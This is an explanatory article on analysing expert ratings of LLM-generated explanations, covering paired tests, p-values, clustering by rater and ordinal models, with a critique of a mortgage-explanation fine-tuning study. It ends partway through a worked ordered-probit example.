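# Expert ratings of LLM-generated explanations: short scales, paired comparisons and p-values

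## Short rating scales, paired ratings and p-values

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write many of the explanations people now read, such as why a lender turned down an application or what a scan report means. When developers reword a system's instructions, swap in a newer model or supply more documents, they need to know whether the explanations got better. The quality of an explanation can't be measured directly, so researchers commonly ask a few experts to score explanations from the old and new versions on a short scale, usually 1 to 5. They average the scores, run a statistical test on the difference and report a p-value, a number between 0 and 1 that many readers mistake for the chance that the change made no difference.

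### The standard study

In the usual design, researchers produce two explanations for each item (a case, question or document that needs explaining), one from the existing system (the baseline) and one from the changed system (the treatment). Experts read both in random order, so that neither version benefits from always coming first, and rate each on several criteria, such as clarity or factual correctness. For each criterion, the researchers subtract the baseline rating from the treatment rating, which gives one paired difference per item and rater. They then test whether these differences centre on zero.

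SummEval, a dataset of rated summaries, involved a typical amount of rating work. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that expert annotators scored 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on fluency, coherence, consistency and relevance, with three ratings for every summary.

A 1–5 rating scale is ordinal, which means that a 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2. On a correctness scale, the lowest step might separate "dangerously wrong" from "wrong", and the highest might separate "correct" from "correct and well put". Suppose a new system raises three explanations from 3 to 4 and lowers one from 3 to 1. Whether it is an improvement depends on how bad a 1 is. The blog post *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* argues that no statistical method can settle such a trade-off without someone taking a position on it. Averaging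 the ratings treats all steps as equal, and statisticians disagree about whether that is acceptable. The tutorial slides *Ordinal Models*, for example, say that t-tests overestimate the information in ordinal data and rank tests underestimate it.

Short scales also produce repeated ratings when there are many items. If a rater scores 100 items from 1 to 5, at least 20 of them must get the same score, as Elangovan and colleagues point out. Differences between two such ratings repeat even more, and many are exactly zero. Textbook versions of the common tests assume that there are no repeated values or zero differences.

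An invented example makes the arithmetic visible. One expert rates the clarity of a baseline and a treatment explanation for each of 12 items:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Treatment | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Difference | +1 | +1 | 0 | +2 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

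The average rating rises from 3.00 to 3.58. The 12 differences are four 0s, six +1s, one −1 and one +2, with a mean of 7/12, or 0.58. One expert gave all 24 ratings, so any conclusion applies at most to other items that the same expert might rate.

### What pairing removes

Some items are easier to explain than others. The explanation of item 1 scored 1 with the old system and 2 with the new one, while the explanation of item 12 scored 5 with both. These differences between items are large compared with the effect of the change, and an analyst who treated the two rows as unrelated groups would have to count all of them as noise.

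Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, shows how much pairing helps. The baseline ratings have a variance of 1.27 and the treatment ratings 1.36. If the rows were unrelated, the variance of a difference between them would be the sum, 2.63. But the rows rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.76, and the variance of the paired differences is smaller by twice their covariance:

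1.27 + 1.36 − 2 × 1.00 = 0.63

Subtracting one system's rating from the other's on each item removes the effect of items being easy or hard for both systems. The mean difference is 0.58 whether or not the ratings are paired, but an unpaired t-test on the 24 ratings gives t = 1.25 and p ≈ 0.23, while the paired test, worked through below, gives t = 2.55 and p ≈ 0.027.

Simulations show the same gain. In *Comparing two samples from an individual Likert question*, Derrick and White drew pairs of values from normal distributions and cut them into five categories, like the graded answers to a Likert question ("strongly disagree" to "strongly agree"). They repeated this 10,000 times for each setting. With 10 pairs, a correlation of 0.75 and medians one category apart, the paired t-test found a significant difference in 40% of runs and the unpaired t-test in 8%. With no correlation, the figures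 were 17% and 19%, so pairing lost little power.

When the groups are unpaired, for instance because different raters scored different items for each system, the rank-based choice is the rank-sum (Mann–Whitney) test. It ranks all the ratings together and compares the rank sums of the two groups.

### The sign test and the meaning of a p-value

The sign test uses only the direction of each difference, and a reader can check its p-value by counting. Without the four zeros, eight differences remain, seven positive and one negative. If the new system were no better or worse than the old one, each of these would be as likely to be positive as negative, like the toss of a fair coin. Eight tosses have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely outcomes. One of those has eight pluses and eight have exactly seven, so the chance of seven or more pluses is 9/256, or 0.035. A researcher who would also have reported an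 equally lopsided result in favor of the old system has to count those outcomes too, which doubles the probability to 18/256, or 0.070. Researchers usually report this two-sided p-value.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no difference (the null hypothesis) and the test's assumptions held. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

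*The ASA Statement on p-Values*, by Wasserstein and Lazar, presents a short statement on the misuse of p-values that the American Statistical Association approved in January 2016, with an account of its drafting. Several of its principles apply directly to rating studies. The p-value of 0.070 above does not mean that there is a 7% probability that the two systems are equally clear, or a 93% probability that the new one is better. The calculation assumes that the systems are equal, so it cannot give the probability that they are. The p-value also does not measure the size of an improvement, because it depends on the number of ratings too. A trivial gain yields a tiny p-value if there are enough ratings, and a large gain can yield an unimpressive one if there are few. A p-value above 0.05 is not evidence that the systems are equal, because many other hypotheses may fit the data as well or better.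 A value close to 0.05, on its own, is only weak evidence against the null hypothesis.

The statement also warns against selective reporting, which is easy to do when a study has several criteria. If a change had no effect, and a study tested it on four independent criteria, each with exactly a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Ratings of clarity and coherence usually move together, which lowers that figure, but readers can't allow for the other tests if a paper reports only the criterion that came out well.

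Dropping the zeros changes the null hypothesis, which becomes that pluses and minuses are equally likely among the items where the expert saw a difference. The University of Minnesota course notes on the sign test give an extreme example. In a dataset with 21 positive differences out of 25, the one-sided p-value is 0.00046. If a million pairs with no difference are added and the zeros are dropped, as most textbooks advise, the p-value is still 0.00046, although the treatment now makes no difference in almost every pair. The notes call this practice "honest cheating". Their conservative alternative counts the zeros as failures to improve. In the 12-pair example, that gives 7 successes in 12 tries and raises the one-sided p-value from 0.035 to 0.39.

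A difference of zero between paired ratings on a five-point scale may mean that the expert found the two explanations equally clear, or that the difference was too small to change the rating by a full point. Item 12's rating could not have improved, because its baseline explanation already had a 5. A sensible report gives the number of zeros, here a third of the items, next to the p-value.

### The signed-rank test

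The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the sizes of the differences, though only through their ranks. With the zeros dropped, the steps are these:

1. Order the eight remaining differences by size, ignoring the sign. Seven have size 1 and one has size 2.
2. Assign ranks. The seven tied differences would occupy ranks 1 to 7, so each gets the average, 4. The +2 gets rank 8.
3. Add the ranks by sign. The positive differences sum to 6 × 4 + 8 = 32 and the single negative one to 4.
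4. Count sign patterns. Under the null hypothesis that the differences are symmetric around zero, all 256 patterns of pluses and minuses are again equally likely. A negative sum of 4 or less arises when nothing is negative (one pattern) or when exactly one of the seven tied differences is (seven patterns). That makes 8/256, and doubling it gives p = 0.0625.

The University of Minnesota notes on this test recommend this full count, since a computer can list the patterns quickly, and warn against reading the p-value from tables that assume no ties. Much software has instead replaced the count with a normal curve. For the 12 pairs, this approximation gives 0.035, or 0.042 with the usual correction for rank sums moving in steps. Older versions of SciPy, a scientific library for Python, switched to the approximation by default whenever the data contained zeros. A later version goes through all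 the patterns if there are 13 pairs or fewer. In R, the statistical language, the standard function gained exact p-values for tied data only recently, according to the release notes of the R Project (2026). Two teams could therefore run the Wilcoxon test on identical ratings, with different versions of the same software, and get p-values on opposite sides of 0.05, so a paper should name the version and the method.

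The analyst again has to decide what to do with zeros. In 1959, John Pratt proposed ranking them with the other differences and then leaving them out of the sums. In the example, the zeros take ranks 1 to 4, the seven tied differences get 8 each and the +2 gets 12. The count is still 8 patterns in 256, and p stays at 0.0625. According to the R Project's current manual page, *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, R uses Pratt's method for exact p-values from version 4.6.0. In other cases, the method can change the result. In Derrick and White's simulation with 10 pairs and a correlation of 0.75, the test detected the one-category shift in 30% of runs when zeros were dropped and in 42% with Pratt's method. With 20 pairs, the figures were 71% and 74%. *On methods of handling ties in the wilcoxon signed-rank test* (1973) showed that each method beats the other in some situations.

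Researchers often choose the signed-rank test because their data are ordinal. That reason is questionable, because the test subtracts one category number from another and then compares the sizes of the differences. According to the page for Kornbrot's alternative test on RDocumentation, a site that hosts manuals for R packages, subtraction has no clear meaning on an ordinal scale, and renumbering the categories can change the p-value even if their order stays the same. If the researchers in the example had labelled the top category 6 instead of 5, every explanation would keep its place in the order, but items 9 and 11 would improve by 2 instead of 1. Five differences of size 1 would then share rank 3, and three of size 2 would share rank 7. Only 6 of the 256 patterns would be at least as extreme as the data in the same direction, so the two-sided p-value would drop from 0.0625 to 0.047. The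 sign test's p-value would stay the same because no difference would change direction. Kornbrot's test avoids the problem by ranking all the original ratings first and then subtracting the ranks.

### The paired t-test

The paired t-test works with the differences as plain numbers. The mean is 7/12 = 0.583. The squared distances of the 12 differences from that mean add up to 6.917; dividing by 11, one less than the number of pairs, gives a variance of 0.629, and its square root is a standard deviation of 0.793. Dividing that by √12 gives the standard error, 0.229, which estimates how much the mean would vary from one set of 12 items to another. The test statistic is the mean over its standard error:

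t = 0.583 / 0.229 = 2.55

Against the t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom (the number of pairs minus one), the two-sided p-value is about 0.027.

This is significant by the usual convention, but the other two results are not. The t-test's p-value is lower because the test uses a smooth curve, not because it averages an ordinal scale. When the counting method is applied to the mean, 8 of the 256 sign patterns give a mean of 0.583 or more, and doubling that proportion gives 0.0625 again. With these ties, exact counting can produce only a few p-values, and the next one below 0.0625 is 2/256, or 0.008. A researcher who requires p below 0.05 is therefore in effect requiring p of 0.008, which here means no negative differences.

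That makes the exact tests conservative, but it doesn't mean the t-test gives too many false alarms. When Derrick and White simulated 10 pairs with no true difference, the paired t-test gave a false alarm in 2.2% to 5.3% of runs in the settings they reported, against a nominal 5%. The signed-rank test, run with zeros dropped and the normal approximation, gave one in 0.8% to 3.8%. They conclude that the paired t-test is "not inappropriate" for a five-point question if its categories are equally spaced, which an ordinal scale does not guarantee.

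The t-test is known to be sensitive to outliers, because one very large difference can shift the mean a lot. On a 1–5 scale no difference can exceed 4, so outliers are less of a problem for ratings than for data such as incomes.

### One point on one rating

Item 8 is the only one whose rating fell, from 3 for the old explanation to 2 for the new one. If the expert had given the new one a 3 as well, the difference would be 0 instead of −1. The seven remaining non-zero differences would all be positive, and only one of the 2⁷ = 128 possible sign patterns has no minus in it. The sign test and the signed-rank test would then both give a two-sided p-value of 2/128, or 0.016. Changing one of the 24 ratings by one point would therefore move both results from "not significant" to comfortably significant.

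The t-test is no less sensitive to small changes in the data. If one of the six +1s had been a 0 and the other data were unchanged, its p-value would have risen from 0.027 to 0.053.

| Differences | Mean | Paired t-test | Signed-rank test (exact) | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As rated | 0.58 | 0.027 | 0.0625 | 0.070 |
| The −1 becomes 0 | 0.67 | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| One +1 becomes 0 | 0.50 | 0.053 | 0.109 | 0.125 |

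Experts often waver by a point, and a one-point change on item 8 should not decide whether a system explains things clearly. The problem is treating p-values as a yes or no. Wasserstein and Lazar object to such "bright-line" rules because a conclusion does not become true on one side of a threshold and false on the other. All three rows of the table support roughly the same reading: this expert tended to find the new explanations a little clearer, but 12 items are too few to be sure.

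### Effect size, confidence interval and the differences themselves

A standardized effect size divides the mean difference by a measure of spread, so that readers can compare studies with different scales. For paired ratings, one common version divides by the standard deviation of the differences, which gives 0.583 / 0.793 = 0.74. Another divides by the typical standard deviation of the ratings, here 1.15, and gives 0.51. Both are legitimate, but the first is larger because pairing removes the variation between items. If a paper reports "effect size 0.74" without naming the denominator, readers may compare it with effect sizes calculated differently. For a scale with labelled categories, the raw difference of 0.58 points is often easier to judge than either effect size.

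A 95% confidence interval shows the uncertainty in the mean difference. It extends 2.20 standard errors to each side of 0.583, from 0.08 to 1.09, where 2.20 is the cut-off of the t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean difference, provided the t-test's assumptions hold. The interval excludes zero, which is equivalent to p being below 0.05, but it also shows how small or large the gain could plausibly be. At the lower end, the change gains about one point for every 12 explanations, and at the upper end it gains more than a point on each. A developer deciding whether to pay for a slower model would want to know that the ratings are compatible with both.

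Psychology journals have asked for effect sizes and confidence intervals for years. The manual of the American Psychological Association, as quoted in *High Impact = High Statistical Standards*, makes them a minimum expectation. Some evidence suggests that reporting intervals helps. According to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, readers who see intervals make fewer mistakes than readers who see significance tests, and they are less inclined to declare flatly that an effect exists or does not. But many readers still overstate how certain it is that a particular interval contains the true value.

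A mean difference and its interval don't show how the differences are distributed across items. A mean difference of 0.58 over 12 items requires only that the differences total +7, and very different sets of ratings can produce that total. If seven items improve by one point and five stay the same, the paired t-test gives p ≈ 0.002. If three items improve by three points, eight stay the same and one falls by two, it gives p ≈ 0.22. In the second case, if the criterion is factual correctness in a medical answer, the item that got worse may matter more than all the rest. Since differences on a 1–5 scale can take only nine values, a study can report the whole distribution in one line. In the original example, one item was worse by a point, four were unchanged, six were better by a point and one was better by two. Readers can then rerun every test in this section and look up the item that got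 worse.

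## Three loan professionals rate explanations of ten mortgage decisions

In the example above, one expert gave all the ratings. Published studies more often use a few experts who each rate several items, so the number of ratings overstates the amount of independent evidence. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2025) reports one such study. It introduces LEXMA, a method for training a language model to approve or deny mortgage applications and explain each decision, in one style for loan officers and another for applicants.

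Cheng and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. They first trained it on example answers that GPT-5 had written for 30,000 real US mortgage applications. The model then generated several answers for each of 15,000 other applications, and the training made it more likely to produce answers whose decision matched the lender's. Nobody scored the explanations, but the researchers expected them to improve because the model writes its explanation before its decision, so rewarding a correct decision also reinforces the explanation that led to it.

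Three loan professionals, two with more than 20 years of experience and one with 14, each reviewed ten mortgage applications. For each application, they read a summary of the file and two anonymized explanations in random order, one from the original ("raw") model and one from the fine-tuned model. They chose one of the two, then rated both from 1 to 5 on three criteria. Risk relevance was whether the explanation focused on factors that matter to the decision. Decision appropriateness was how well the reasons and the proposed decision fitted the file. Explainability was how well the text conveyed why the model made its decision.

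| Criterion | Raw model | Fine-tuned model | Difference | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk relevance | 3.4 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 2.466 | 0.026 |
| Decision appropriateness | 2.2 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 3.258 | 0.005 |
| Explainability | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 3.182 | 0.006 |

The experts chose the fine-tuned model's explanation in 24 of the 30 reviews. The three rating differences are large for a five-point scale, and all are statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

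### What counts as one observation

A two-sided sign test that treats the reviews as independent gives a p-value of about 0.0014 for 24 choices out of 30.

But the 30 reviews came from only three people. An expert who likes short explanations will tend to pick the shorter one, so ten such choices add little more evidence than one would. The unit of analysis is whatever a test counts as one independent observation. If it is the expert, the study has three observations. Even if all three experts favored the fine-tuned model, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 2/8, or 0.25, so no result could have been significant.

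The application could also be the unit of analysis. The paper does not say whether the experts all read the same ten applications. If they did, each application received three votes, and the result depends on how the six votes for the raw model were distributed. The paper's total of 24 votes for the fine-tuned model does not show this. If the six votes fell on six different applications, the fine-tuned model would have a majority on all ten, and p would be 0.002. If they fell in pairs on three applications, it would have a majority on only seven, and p would be 0.34.

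Researchers have to choose the unit based on what they want to generalize to. They can test across applications to find out whether these three experts would also prefer the new explanations for other applications, or across experts to find out whether other loan professionals would agree with them. A lender that wants to give the system to all its loan officers needs to know both.

A t-test can still give a significant result with three experts, because it uses the sizes of their average differences as well as the directions. With two degrees of freedom, t has to exceed 4.30. Suppose the experts' average improvements in explainability were 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. Their mean would match the published 1.2, and p would be about 0.035. If the averages were 0.4, 1.2 and 2.0, the mean would be the same but p would be about 0.12. Cheng and colleagues give only the pooled means. Readers could have run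 this test if the paper had also given each expert's average, which would have added three numbers per criterion.

### The design effect

Counting 30 observations assumes that an expert's ten reviews are unrelated, and counting three assumes that they are copies of one another. The design effect describes the cases in between:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of ratings per cluster, which is 10 because each expert made ten reviews. ICC is the intraclass correlation, which for paired ratings is the share of the variance in the differences that lies between clusters (here, experts) rather than within them. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses the same definition for a software experiment that repeated each task several times. Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the number of independent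 ratings that would carry about as much information.

The same adjustment is roughly right for the experts' choices. If the experts had chosen at random, the fine-tuned model would have received 15 of the 30 choices on average, with a standard deviation of 2.74. It received 24, which is 3.29 standard deviations above that average. Adjusting for clustering divides that figure by the square root of the design effect.

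| ICC | Design effect | Equivalent independent reviews | Approximate p for 24 of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 30 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 21 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 16 | 0.017 |
| 0.2 | 2.80 | 11 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 5.50 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 3 | 0.30 |

The preference for the fine-tuned model stays significant if the ICC is below about 0.2. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most ICCs between 0 and 0.20, but those describe groups of people, such as students who share a seminar, and the tastes of loan professionals may cluster more or less strongly. The p-values in the table are also somewhat too low, because they treat the ICC as known and three experts are far too few to estimate it.

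Even a low ICC can greatly reduce the effective sample size when each rater scores hundreds of items. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, asked three fluent Bangla speakers to rate the emojis that eight language models had chosen to summarize 290 sentences, which produced 6,960 ratings. Of the 28 pairs of models, 19 differed significantly when sentences were the units of analysis, but none did when raters were. The published variances imply an ICC of slightly less than 0.1 for the difference between two models, which with m = 290 gives a design effect above 25. The 870 paired ratings for any two models therefore carry about as much information as 30 to 35 independent ones. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters, and that adding sentences could not make up for having only three.

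The mortgage study should not be dismissed because of that result. The mortgage explanations differed by 1.0 to 1.7 points, while the best and worst of the eight emoji models were only 0.34 points apart, and disagreement between raters that hides a small difference may not hide a large one.

### Mixed-effects models

The design effect handles one kind of cluster at a time. If the experts read the same applications, the mortgage ratings cluster twice, by expert and by application. A mixed-effects model deals with both at once. For one rating by one rater of one item, it can be written as:

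rating = (β₀ + a₀ + b₀) + (β₁ + a₁ + b₁) × T + e

T is 0 for the baseline explanation and 1 for the treatment. The fixed effects, β₀ and β₁, are the average baseline rating and the average improvement with the treatment. The a and b terms are random effects, which vary by rater and by item respectively. The random intercepts allow for some raters being more generous than others (a₀) and some items being easier to explain (b₀). The random slopes allow for the possibility that raters differ in how much they favor the treatment (a₁) and that the treatment helps more on some items than on others (b₁). The last term, e, is the remaining noise. The model estimates how widely the random effects vary, since a new study would have other raters and items.

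Subtracting the baseline rating from the treatment rating leaves β₁ + a₁ + b₁ plus noise. Pairing thus removes the generosity of the rater and the difficulty of the item, but each rater's preference for one version remains. With three raters and ten shared items, the variance of the average difference is

variance(a₁)/3 + variance(b₁)/10 + variance(noise)/30

Adding applications shrinks the second and third terms and does nothing to the first.

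*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with an invented test of two cat foods on seven cats, each of which tries both recipes on four days. Some cats eat more of everything, and some happen to prefer one recipe. A model with random intercepts but no random slopes accounts for differences in appetite but not in taste, so it treats four meals by a tuna-loving cat as four separate pieces of evidence for tuna. Barr and colleagues found that such models can produce very high rates of false positives. A paper that reports "a mixed-effects model with raters as random effects" leaves out an important detail, which is whether the model let raters' preferences vary.

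Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured how often a significance test gives a false alarm when the analysis ignores which rater gave each rating. They asked 60 people to rate computer-written summaries on seven-point scales and fitted a mixed-effects ordinal regression, a model for ordered categories. They then simulated new studies of 100 documents with three ratings per summary, setting the differences between the systems to zero but keeping the raters' individual preferences. When the same three people rated everything, the t-test gave a false alarm in about 40% of these studies instead of the nominal 5%. With 60 raters, the rate was about 8%. It fell to 5% only when every rater judged a single document and the analysis averaged the ratings for each document.

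The 40% false-positive rate does not apply directly to the mortgage study, where each expert made only 10 reviews. Under the design effect formula, a 40% rate at 100 documents per rater corresponds to an ICC of about 0.04. With 10 reviews per rater, the same ICC would give a false-positive rate of about 10%, which is double what the researchers intended but far below 40%. The rate could be higher if loan professionals differ from one another more than the people who rated the summaries.

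Steen and Markert also surveyed 95 human evaluations of summaries and found that only 26 fully described how many people took part and who rated what. Without that information, readers can't calculate a design effect. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) show how much the design effect can matter even with many raters. They resampled real ratings of 350 chatbot conversations by 123 people to compare a simulated model with a deliberately worsened copy. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation and 0.045 when they kept each person's ratings together.

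A mixed-effects model would not have solved the mortgage study's main problem, because three experts provide very little information about how much experts vary. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, simulated data with two to eight groups and found that estimates of the variation between groups became reasonably stable only with about five or more groups. With fewer, the software often estimated the variation as exactly zero, a result called a "singular fit". The model then behaves much as if the groups did not exist, and in their simulations its false-positive rate was about 10%. In such cases, they advise switching to fixed effects for the groups. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, found, however, that having few groups did little harm to the estimate of the main effect. Researchers with three experts can fit the model, but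 they should also report each expert's results.

### Checking a printed table

A t-value and its degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so a reader who has t and p can work out the degrees of freedom. These reveal how many observations the test used. A paired t-test on 30 differences has 29 degrees of freedom, and an unpaired test on two sets of 30 ratings has 58. Any spreadsheet can calculate the p-value that each would give:

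| Criterion | t | Printed p | p with 58 | p with 29 | p with 16 | p with 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk relevance | 2.466 | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| Decision appropriateness | 3.258 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Explainability | 3.182 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The printed values match 15 degrees of freedom on all three criteria, and 16 on two of them. They do not match 29, which is what the 30 observations reported in the note under the paper's table would give.

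A paired test on 16 complete pairs, which would have 15 degrees of freedom, does not fit the means in the table either. Whole-number ratings must add up to a whole number. Thirty ratings with a mean of 3.4 add up to 102, but 16 would add up to 54.4.

A reader can also check the t-values against the limits of the scale. For decision appropriateness, a mean difference of 1.7 and a t of 3.258 imply a standard error of 0.52. If the test used 30 paired differences, their standard deviation was 0.52 × √30, or 2.86. If the two ratings in each pair were unrelated, the standard deviation could not exceed 2.60 with these means, even if the experts had used only 1s and 5s. A value of 2.86 is possible only if experts tended to rate one explanation low when they rated the other high.

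None of this identifies the test that Cheng and colleagues ran, which they could have made clear by naming it and giving its degrees of freedom. The mismatch barely affects the size of the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for risk relevance runs from 0.14 to 1.86 points with 15 degrees of freedom and from 0.17 to 1.83 with 29. Both intervals are wide, and neither accounts for clustering. In January 2026, the preprint server listed only one version of the paper, submitted on 10 December 2025, and no correction.

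### Better explanations or better decisions

The two models did not always explain the same decision. Fine-tuning raised the share of test applications on which the model agreed with the lender from 62.7% to 84.5%. Lenders approved about three-quarters of the applications, so a system that approved everyone would have beaten the raw model. An expert who thinks a decision is wrong is likely to mark down the reasons for it. The ratings may therefore have risen because the decisions got better, even if the model became no better at explaining them.

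Cheng and colleagues give one such case. A borrower with an income of $42,000 wanted to refinance a home with a $205,000 loan, and the lender refused. The raw model's output approved the loan, while the fine-tuned model's output denied it, with the explanation that the income could not support the debt. A rater who preferred the second output might have preferred the denial, the reasoning or both.

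The accuracy figures show how often this could have happened. Since there are only two possible decisions, the models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The raw model was wrong on 37.3% of applications and the fine-tuned one on 15.5%, so they disagreed on at least 21.8% and at most 52.8%, or between two and five applications in a typical set of ten.

If experts always chose the explanation with the correct decision, and picked at random when both decisions were right or both were wrong, they would choose the fine-tuned model in 50% of reviews plus half the gain in accuracy. That is 61%, or about 18 of the 30 reviews. They actually chose it in 24. If the ten applications were typical and the experts agreed with the lenders, the model's more accurate decisions explain part of the preference but probably not all of it. With so few reviews, the difference of six could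 still be partly due to chance.

This hardly matters to a lender choosing between the two systems, because the same system produces both the better decisions and the better explanations. Cheng and colleagues treat a correct decision as a precondition for a good explanation. But the experiment can't establish the more interesting claim, that training on decisions improves explanations apart from making the decisions better. Researchers could test that by having both models explain a decision fixed in advance. They could also report the ratings separately for the applications on which the models agreed, which in this study would be roughly five to eight out of ten.

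### A larger panel of consumers

Cheng and colleagues also tested the explanations meant for applicants. They recruited 110 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and excluded two who finished too quickly. The remaining 108 rated messages for about five applications each, which produced 536 paired reviews. They preferred the fine-tuned model's message in 418 of them, or 78%, almost the same share as among the experts. That model's messages also scored higher on all seven criteria, with differences ranging from 0.37 points for fairness to 0.76 for satisfaction, and every p-value was below 0.001.

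These gains are smaller than the experts' but come from many more people. With m = 5, the design effect cannot exceed 5, even if each participant's five differences were identical. If the original test treated all 536 reviews as independent, dividing the smallest of the seven t-values, 6.64, by √5 gives 2.97, and p is still about 0.004. Clustering by participant therefore can't plausibly explain these gains, although it could have explained the experts'.

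A larger panel doesn't separate opinions of the explanations from opinions of the decisions, and here the problem is worse. Cheng and colleagues asked participants which message they would prefer to receive as the applicant, and most applicants would rather hear that they got the loan. The paper doesn't state how often each model approved applications, but this can be calculated from the reported accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's approvals that the lender also approved, and recall is the share of the lender's approvals that the model matched. With the accuracy, they show that lenders approved about 76% of the test applications. A model's approval rate is its recall times 0.76, divided by its precision, which is about 59% for the raw model and 88% for the fine-tuned one.

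If participants always preferred an approval to a denial and otherwise chose at random, they would choose the fine-tuned model about 65% of the time. That would account for roughly half of its lead over an even split, if the applications they saw resembled the test set.

Much of the increase in approvals came from the last stage of training, which rewarded the model only for readable and polite messages. During this stage, precision fell from 0.898 to 0.830 and recall rose from 0.889 to 0.967. The two changes cancelled out in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and stayed at 0.893, and Cheng and colleagues describe the model's predictive performance as essentially unchanged. The model went from approving about three in ten of the applications that the lender had denied to approving about six in ten. It writes its message before it decides, so training it to sound friendlier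 may also have made it more lenient. Some participants who preferred the friendlier message were probably choosing the approval of a loan that the lender had refused.

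## Film ratings and the choice between t-tests, rank tests and ordinal regression

Cheng and colleagues compared average ratings, as most researchers do with a 1–5 scale. An average treats every step of the scale as equal, and that assumption sometimes determines which of two things gets the higher rating. The best-known examples come from film reviews. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, compared two ways of analyzing Amazon star ratings for 36 films, a dataset that Kruschke (2021) later reanalyzed. A metric model, such as a t-test, treats four stars as the number 4, whereas an ordinal regression treats each rating as an unseen continuous judgement that the rater has sorted into one of five categories.

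For some pairs of films, the t-test and the ordinal regression give opposite answers. In an example from the slides *Ordinal Models*, film 10 scored higher than film 5 by 0.14 standard deviations in the t-test (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.23), but lower by 0.20 standard deviations in the ordinal regression (interval 0.09 to 0.31). Both differences are statistically significant. The blog post *Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018) reports the same kind of conflict for another pair, using two models that differed only in how they treated the star ratings.

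The slides' author admits cherry-picking the pair and adds that nobody knows how often metric and ordinal models disagree in practice. Few researchers would notice a disagreement, judging by Liddell and Kruschke's survey of articles that mentioned the word "Likert" in three leading psychology journals. Every article that analyzed ordinal data used a metric model. The slides give the number of articles as 68.

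Liddell and Kruschke demonstrate three errors that a metric model can produce. It can indicate a difference when the underlying means are equal (a false alarm), fail to detect a difference when they are not (a miss), or put the means in the wrong order (a reversal). Averaging several ordinal questions does not remove the problem. However, the underlying means cannot be observed, so whether these results count as errors depends on the model that defines those means.

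### The ordered-probit model

Liddell and Kruschke used the ordered-probit model, a common form of ordinal regression. It assumes that the unseen judgements of a film, or of a system's explanations, follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Four thresholds, τ₁ to τ₄, cut this distribution into five categories. A judgement below τ₁ becomes a 1, a judgement between τ₁ and τ₂ becomes a 2, and so on. The probability of a rating of k or lower is therefore

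P(rating ≤ k) = Φ((τₖ − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Subtracting the probability for k − 1 from the probability for k gives the probability of a rating of exactly k.

Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, show how to calculate the thresholds from ratings. If 10% of ratings are 1s, the first threshold lies at −1.28 on the standard normal scale, because 10% of the distribution lies below that point. If another 15% are 2s, the second lies at −0.67, with 25% of the distribution below it. The thresholds must be in order, but the model doesn't need them to be evenly spaced. In practice, software estimates them together with the differences between systems.

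The underlying scale has no natural zero or unit, so most software sets μ to 0 and σ to 1 for the baseline. Kruschke instead fixes the outer thresholds at 1.5 and 4.5, so that μ can be read roughly as a star rating. He gives all films the same thresholds, since everyone used the same scale, but lets each film have its own μ and σ, with a large σ for a film that divides opinion.

### A worked reversal

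Suppose the thresholds are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, so that even the steps are equal. The explanations of system A have an underlying mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1. System B has a higher mean, 4.8, but is much less consistent, with a standard deviation of 2.5. For a rating of 3 or lower, the formula gives Φ((3.5 − 4.5)/1) = Φ(−1), or 15.9%, for A, and Φ((3.5 − 4.8)/2.5) = Φ(−0.52), or 30.2%, for B. Repeating this at each threshold gives the full distributions:

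| System | μ | σ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 13.6% | 34.1% | 50.0% | 4.32 |
| B | 4.8 | 2.5 | 9.3% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 15.1% | 54.8% | 3.97 |

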